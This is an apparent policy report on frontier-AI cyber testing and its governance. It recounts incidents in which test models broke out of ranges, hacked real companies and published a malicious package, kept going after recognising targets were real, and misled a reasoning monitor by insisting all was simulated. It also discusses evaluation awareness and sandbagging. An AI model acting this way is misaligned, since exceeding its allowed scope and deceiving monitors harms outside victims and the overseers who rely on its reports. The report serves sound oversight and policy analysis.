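A week before AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found, and the company identified a fourth in August.

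All four occurred in CTFs built by Irregular. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
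| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

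The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. This rate is not directly comparable with AISI's ten runs in 122 as a measure of safety, because AISI ran a hard task with open internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason to look outside the test environment. Anthropic's first search also missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as severe.

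When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so victims' reports would not have revealed the problem. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

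In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

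### Repairs, and the price of a sealed range

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that by 9 September Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Models can therefore come out while a tester is repairing its systems, though the timing alone does not show that the pause was the reason Anthropic bypassed AISI.

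On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had made three changes, with support from the NCSC:

- **Internet access.** Testers must now justify giving a model access, and AISI planned finer controls over what the model can reach from a range.
- **Live monitoring.** AISI watches evaluations as they run, using monitoring meant to flag or block actions outside the task.
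- **Test design.** Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limit in advance what it could do. AISI also promised extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and have a solution by the intended route.

The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and live monitoring addresses this weakness. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after an incident would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

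Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents, and those that can block actions live reliably did. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well.

Tests that restrict internet access may understate what a model could do for real attackers, who can look things up and download tools. OpenAI says AISI had left the internet open so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. But open access can also inflate scores, because searching for a published solution is a common way to cheat.

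Finer controls could keep some of the realism by letting a model download ordinary tools but not contact strangers. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations. But testers have to predict which connections a model could misuse, and AISI had not predicted that a model would use access meant for downloading tools to create fake identities and message real people.

A supposedly sealed range can also have gaps. OpenAI's models found a flaw in their range, and Irregular's range had an open connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about. Thesis9 notes that set-up errors continued after AISI's repairs, including the one that gave GPT-6.2 Astra its head start on Zero Energy. That range had no internet access, so the error did not endanger outsiders.

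It is hard to check for an intended solution in a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted path, so testers may set a near-impossible task without knowing it. AISI says there is good reason to think that such tasks push models towards breaking the rules. This makes the case for sealing such a range especially strong.

Clearer instructions might prevent some incidents. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were out of bounds. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limiting permissions and rehearsing emergency shutdowns.

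Anthropic's experiments support the warning. It re-ran its models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue the attack when given clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given clearer signs that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Instructions may therefore work well for one model and poorly for another, and testers cannot know which until they test the model. In a later analysis of its own incident, AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

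### Models that think they are in a simulation

A model may correctly recognise that a cyber range is a simulation, which makes it hard to know whether it would act the same way elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that safety tests could be less reliable when models recognise that they are being evaluated. Recent frontier models have produced text that explicitly mentions being evaluated.

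This awareness could distort results in either direction. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave more cautiously because it suspects someone is judging it. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Mythos 5's stated belief does not seem to fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. Mythos 5 had also noted several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This suggests the model's belief was partly a justification for continuing, though Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity only weakly supports this interpretation.

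AISI is less certain about its own incident, and in its technical report, which Willison quotes, it leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The answer affects what the incident implies about ordinary use, because a model that mistakes people for characters in an exercise might behave well once it knows they are real, whereas a model that knows and carries on would need different training.

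Newer models behaved better when Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents. In a CTF whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

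XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's hypothesis is better training, and there is some evidence for it, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that result also came from a test, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network.

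Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether it would attack outsiders during a cyber exercise. AISI used language models to simulate the whole scenario, so none of Astra's actions could reach a real system (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. AISI found that Astra took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

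This kind of test is much safer than an open range and lets researchers repeat a scenario with several models. But the 29.2% figure does not predict how often Astra would attack real projects. Even the comparison with older models could mislead if Astra recognises simulations more or less often than they do.

Making a test look real enough to prevent this is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

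This problem affects evidence about capability less than evidence about behaviour. An exploit that works on an accurate copy of a system should work on the original, whatever the model believed when it wrote the exploit. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. Estimates of how often a model would overstep its instructions are weaker still, because its beliefs about the situation could directly affect the result. The incidents of 2026 involved real systems, but they were few and accidental, and in Anthropic's cases the testers had told the models that everything was simulated.

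## What governments now ask of cyber testing

AISI cannot make a company submit a model for testing, so Anthropic was free to release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. Some governments have now written rules about testing. The US federal government has its own classified cyber test and asks developers to cooperate voluntarily. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and lets them choose the methods. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York will require the same from January 2027. None of these rules names a public benchmark or cyber range.

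### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to the strongest models.

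The Departments of the Treasury, War (the Pentagon) and Homeland Security share the work. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and Homeland Security acts through CISA. The three only have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should evaluate models. The order largely favoured the spy agencies.

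Under the order, a model that reaches a certain level of cyber capability becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify that level, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it doesn't define the term. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, adds that the order leaves open which factors will decide whether a model is covered and how much the public will learn about them.

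The director of the NSA makes the determination, but the order is worded loosely enough to allow three readings of what that covers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes it as deciding which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the role as both setting the standard and applying it. US Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials, describes it as deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

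The threshold determines whether a model is covered, not whether it can be released. The developer of a covered model can offer it to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come later than the partners' access. The early access is partly for defence. The order also tells CISA's parent department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so a high score can lead to wider use of a model as well as more scrutiny.

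The order requires the government to have a test but does not require developers to take it. It also states that this section cannot be used to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

### A finished framework that few have read

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

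According to Axios, the benchmark and threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. The government chose separately to keep the framework private. The White House official said the government does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner says it is unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently does not always prevent this, because AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

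Officials and unnamed sources have disclosed some of the contents. According to Defense One, the White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports more narrowly that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. Either way, the programme does little about strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers also have little reason to volunteer. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

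The tests may be less new than the secrecy suggests. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. According to NIST (2026), developers in those evaluations frequently supplied CAISI with models whose safeguards had been reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. No public document confirms that the new programme works the same way.

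The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies had agreed, or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully operating. "Access" might mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on a government system, or testing it.

Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. This gives the NSA practical knowledge that few testers have, but the agency judging how dangerous a model is may also want to use it, and may have its own reasons for keeping the results secret.

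### What happened to the public tests

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources quoted in The Wall Street Journal. Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security problems in Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

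The pause was not complete, or did not last. CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July. NIST has since listed work on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a draft guide to evaluating uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. (NIST now calls the centre CAISSI.)

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are both Chinese open-weight models, and American models appear in the Kimi report only as a comparison. So the US government still publishes results for models outside its secret programme, while results for the models the programme is meant for are mostly unpublished. American readers who want a government test of GPT-6.2 Astra have to rely on Britain's. Resources may be part of the reason, since AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI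 the AI agency we need*.

### How voluntary the programme is

Critics doubt that developers are free to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, bases its case on the timing of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center infers that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

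That inference is reasonable but unproven. OpenAI confirmed a request but not a threat, and the Center itself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These events also happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they show how much pressure the government can apply rather than how the framework works. Export controls rest on separate legal powers, and the order's promise not to create a licence does not limit them.

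In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute argues that developers can choose whether to hand over access but not whether their model is labeled a covered model, because the NSA decides that with a benchmark they can neither see nor contest. This is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. For an unreleased model, the agency presumably needs that help to run the benchmark, so labeling and access are harder to separate. The order attaches no duty to the label, although customers or other agencies could.

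The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the programme could miss dangerous models: developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Thirty days is enough to run a good test that already exists, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range within four days. But that range had taken months to build, so thirty days is not enough to develop a new test for a model with unexpected abilities.

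### The case for secrecy and the case against

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that public ones become less useful over time, because later models may learn the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI compiled its internal set of newer V8 flaws for the same reason.

A government test may also contain material that nobody should publish. If the NSA uses unpatched vulnerabilities, or copies of networks that the military or a power company relies on, publishing the tasks would give attackers a list of targets. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train or configure a model to score slightly below it.

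Secrecy might improve comparisons between companies, because a single government tester could give every model the same scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. But a hospital choosing what to defend against would not learn which of two models was better at carrying out attacks, even though an NSA official would.

The objections are mostly about error and fairness. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when one agency both writes and applies the standard, no outside expert can catch its mistakes. AISI made a set-up error on Zero Energy, and outsiders could allow for it only because AISI disclosed it. A similar error in a classified range could directly affect a decision about a model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly objects that when an evaluation is hidden, people outside the process learn neither the criteria nor the reasons for an outcome.

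Fairness matters most to smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that only big companies have read the rules and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and allegations that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption.

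These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. Contamination justifies hiding the tasks, but not who gets early access, how long a review can last or what a developer can do about a wrong decision. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but wants the rest made public. When she wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

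De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published simple thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is limited because a company can read a key length off its own product, whereas a published threshold for hacking ability would mean little without the test conditions, which would reveal something about the test.

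Governments can report on cyber tests without revealing much. AISI does not release its range, The Last Ones, so developers have not been able to train on it, as far as anyone knows. But AISI has published the number of steps, the token budget, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, so readers can judge how much ten attempts prove. A classified programme could probably publish the same information for some of its tests, though not for one built around a vulnerability that attackers could still exploit.

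### What the EU, California and New York require

| Rule | Must the developer test? | Does the rule name a test? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, a classified government benchmark | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if the model has systemic risk | No | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
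| California's SB 53 | Yes, under a framework the developer writes | No | The public, in summary |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, under a framework the developer writes | No | The public, in summary |

The EU goes furthest in requiring tests. Its AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to bring out harmful behaviour. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

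The EU decides which models its duties cover by the amount of computation used in training, so a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will be covered, whereas the NSA has to measure a model's hacking ability first. De Mooy points out that later training can make a model much more capable without using much more computation, and that more efficient methods can keep a strong model below the EU's threshold. The EU's duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk that companies offer in Europe, while the American programme excludes open-weight models.

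The Act does not specify a cyber test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Cyber offence is one of four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess. This risk includes making attacks easier for unskilled people and making skilled attackers more effective. The code's examples include automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

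Signatories can choose among benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming and other methods, but the code sets conditions on quality. Developers have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker would. If a company tested its model with a small token budget and a poor scaffold, then reported that the model could not take over a network, it would have trouble meeting that condition.

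The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter in cyber testing, where few organisations have suitable ranges and some of those, such as Irregular, already work for the developers.

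The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may learn little more about a European evaluation than about an American one. But in Europe the developer has a legal duty to carry out the evaluation, under public rules. Two developers could still meet that duty with completely different tests.

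California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers do not have to use outside evaluators, and they can remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

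The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only part of what cyber tests measure. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Ranges such as The Last Ones are relevant to this oversight condition because the model works through the network alone. A model that writes excellent exploits for a human criminal is a more likely danger, but seems to fall outside the cyber part of the definition.

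New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed that June was stricter, requiring developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. The governor agreed to sign in return for amendments that brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California generally allows 15 days. Neither state specifies which tests to run, so a company could satisfy both laws with a system card that describes its own benchmarks, even if the results can't be compared with a rival's.

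### Chinese standards and bills in Congress

No published Chinese national standard appears to set a test of how well a model can attack computers. The main standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers training data, harmful content and the security of the service. Providers test their models with banks of questions, which would not show whether a model can break into a network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists automated cyberattacks among AI's risks but does not include a way to measure them.

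None of the main proposals in Washington had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would give Commerce the lead on testing, whereas the executive order gave it a consulting role. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of licence that the executive order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add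 independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy.

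## What regulators could require for comparable results

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A competitor with an equally capable model might not announce anything similar, because each company defines its own danger levels and chooses its own tests. Current laws mostly allow this. Some proposals would define the danger levels more precisely, while others would change who does the testing, how much access testers get or what they disclose.

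### How company thresholds differ

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a company intends to add precautions, such as stronger safeguards or restricted access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Most are variations on two capabilities: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carrying out a whole attack without human help.

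| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
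| Anthropic | A single threshold | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example through new exploit chains or intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do by itself. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds, which depends in turn on how many attackers would use it and what they could do without it. Anthropic's threshold covers both helping attackers and automating attacks. A model that helped skilled criminals work much faster but could not complete an attack alone might cross the Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level is probably closer to those two thresholds.

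The three companies also need different evidence. Astra's success on Zero Energy is directly relevant to OpenAI's definition. For Google DeepMind's, testers would also need to know how much the model helps attackers beyond the tools they already have. Testing for one of Anthropic's examples, an intrusion that is hard to detect, requires a range with people or software monitoring for intrusions.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, which makes thresholds harder to compare. Its members also have no agreed definition of state-of-the-art security, so a "hardened" target at one company might be an ordinary one at another. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), still a draft, could eventually help with the first problem. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

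Regulators would inherit these problems if they adopted the companies' frameworks unchanged. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

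Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors. If each company accepts whatever its rivals have already released, standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing reckless. But companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's best commitments, since a framework that combined those already in use would score 54%.

### Thresholds based on probability

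Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose replacing yes-or-no thresholds with estimates of probability. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that company thresholds draw on six elements:

- the skill of the attacker whom the model helps
- the model's ability to devise new attack strategies
- its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws
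- its usefulness for attacks on infrastructure
- its ability to carry out operations with several stages
- its ability to automate a whole attack

A few companies have attached numbers to these elements. Magic, which develops AI for programming, includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a level at which people became more than twice as productive at key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that level. Numbers like these would be easier to check than "significant" help, as long as testers agreed on the baseline.

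Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold into measurable parts and combine them in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence others. Each node has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the success of an attack depends on the attacker's tools, *a*, and the victim's defences, *d*, and that these two are independent. The network calculates:

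P(success) = Σ P(success | a, d) × P(a) × P(d)

For each combination of tools and defences, the network multiplies the chance of success under that combination by the chance that the combination occurs, then adds the results. When there is new evidence, such as a test result or a report of real attacks, the network updates the probabilities of all connected nodes.

When data are scarce, researchers can ask experts for an estimate and count it as a certain number of observations. Suppose experts put a model's success rate at 50%, and researchers give this estimate the weight of ten runs. If the model then succeeds in three of ten actual runs, the combined estimate is (5 + 3) ÷ 20, or 40%. With more runs, the experts' estimate would matter less.

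The paper's main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or access. It cites an experiment in which people clicked links in 54% of messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The AI did as well as human experts. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. One illustrative network links the model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

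Jackson and colleagues do not calculate a final risk for this network, but the cited figures can illustrate one part of it. If a filter caught 97.25% of messages and people clicked on the rest at the same rates as before, about 1.5% of the AI's messages would succeed, compared with 0.3% of ordinary ones. If the filter caught only 90%, the AI's success rate would rise to 5.4%. The risk therefore depends heavily on the defences, which a test of the model's persuasiveness alone would not measure. These percentages are only illustrative because real attackers would adapt their messages to the filter.

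The method is not ready to be used to decide whether a company can release a model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard way exists to turn evaluation results into probabilities. Simple networks often record only success or failure, so they miss partial successes, and the industry reports that would supply much of the data may exaggerate threats. Two agencies could feed the same Zero Energy result into different networks and get different risk estimates. The networks would at least show where the agencies disagreed, unlike a verdict of "Critical". Society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

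The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably. It suggests that developers might first use training compute to identify models that need attention, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its relevant capabilities have materially changed. This would be simpler than estimating a probability of harm, but the reference model would have to stay available, as Irregular found with its snapshots.

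### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator's results also depend on how much time and access the developer allows. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be too little time even to repeat a failed run.

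To make such differences visible, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending requests and reading the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, and further training on the evaluator's own examples | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
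| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Two kinds of access matter for cyber tests because they let evaluators test a model without its safeguards: a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off misuse filters. Neither requires access to the model's internals. Deeper levels of access could reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, since further training can bring out behaviour that the model does not normally show.

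Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model without safeguards, and supervising a long test takes staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during the 20 days, so evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risks by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements. But such agreements can give the developer a say in what the public learns, as METR's agreement with OpenAI did.

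### What a comparable report would disclose

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of a voluntary guide for people who run benchmarks in January 2026. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators state what they want to measure, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also warns that more reasoning effort can raise scores and that internet access can let a model look up answers.

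The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. The network consists of government bodies from the EU and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators who adjust their method during testing record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record could reveal unequal effort, for example if a developer spent weeks improving the scaffold for its own model but ran a competitor's model with default settings.

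The two guides and other proposals cover many of the conditions that have changed scores in published tests, but neither guide is a complete checklist for a cyber range.

| Item to disclose | An example of why it matters | Who asks for it, or comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Two versions of Mythos Preview got different results on AISI's ranges | Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab asks for the model; Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have access to checkpoints |
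| Scaffold | A harness lifted Booz Allen's 15th-place model level with the leader | Nuwa; Charnock and colleagues |
| Budget | No model completed The Last Ones with under 30 million tokens | Nuwa; the NIST draft covers the effect of cost |
| Number of runs | Three successes in ten could mean a true rate of 11% or 60% | Charnock and colleagues |
| Safeguards | A model that refuses can look incapable | Frontier Model Forum; Charnock and colleagues |
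| Starting access | A set-up error gave models a foothold in Zero Energy | Nuwa, as part of the test environment |
| Defences | AI defenders cut attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55% | Frontier Model Forum, which sees a need for an agreed standard of good security |
| Hints | Detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's average on AgentCyberRange's networks from 31.7% to 46.3% | The International Network, through its record of changes to prompts |
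| Refusals | Counting refused runs as failures might have halved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the same networks | The International Network, where evaluators change prompts to reduce refusals |
| Uncertainty | The ranking of two models may be due to chance | NIST; Charnock and colleagues |

The proposals are most specific about the model, the scaffold and statistics. They cover starting access, defences and hints in less detail, although these matter especially in cyber ranges. One reason is that the International Network wrote its guide mainly for question-based tests and excluded tests of agents, although it says many of the same practices apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members were still discussing how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July.

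Separate statistical guidance from NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of tasks that the benchmark represents. A confidence interval calculated from ten runs on The Last Ones describes only the first, so a report that gives only this interval could still make the result seem more general than it is.

Much of the information that Charnock and colleagues discuss would go to evaluators in confidence, which could improve a test without helping the public compare it with others. Publishing everything would be unwise, since details of a misuse filter could help people bypass it. But naming a scaffold and its version, as the AgentCyberRange paper does, reveals much less than publishing the scaffold's design.

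### One common test

The most direct way to compare models is to give them the same tasks and score them the same way, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3 and its American rivals.

NIST has started a common test outside cybersecurity. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency will grade models on data available only through the programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, developers do not see the test data in advance, and the first evaluations cover models that work with both images and text. A similar test of cyber capabilities could make memorization less of a problem.

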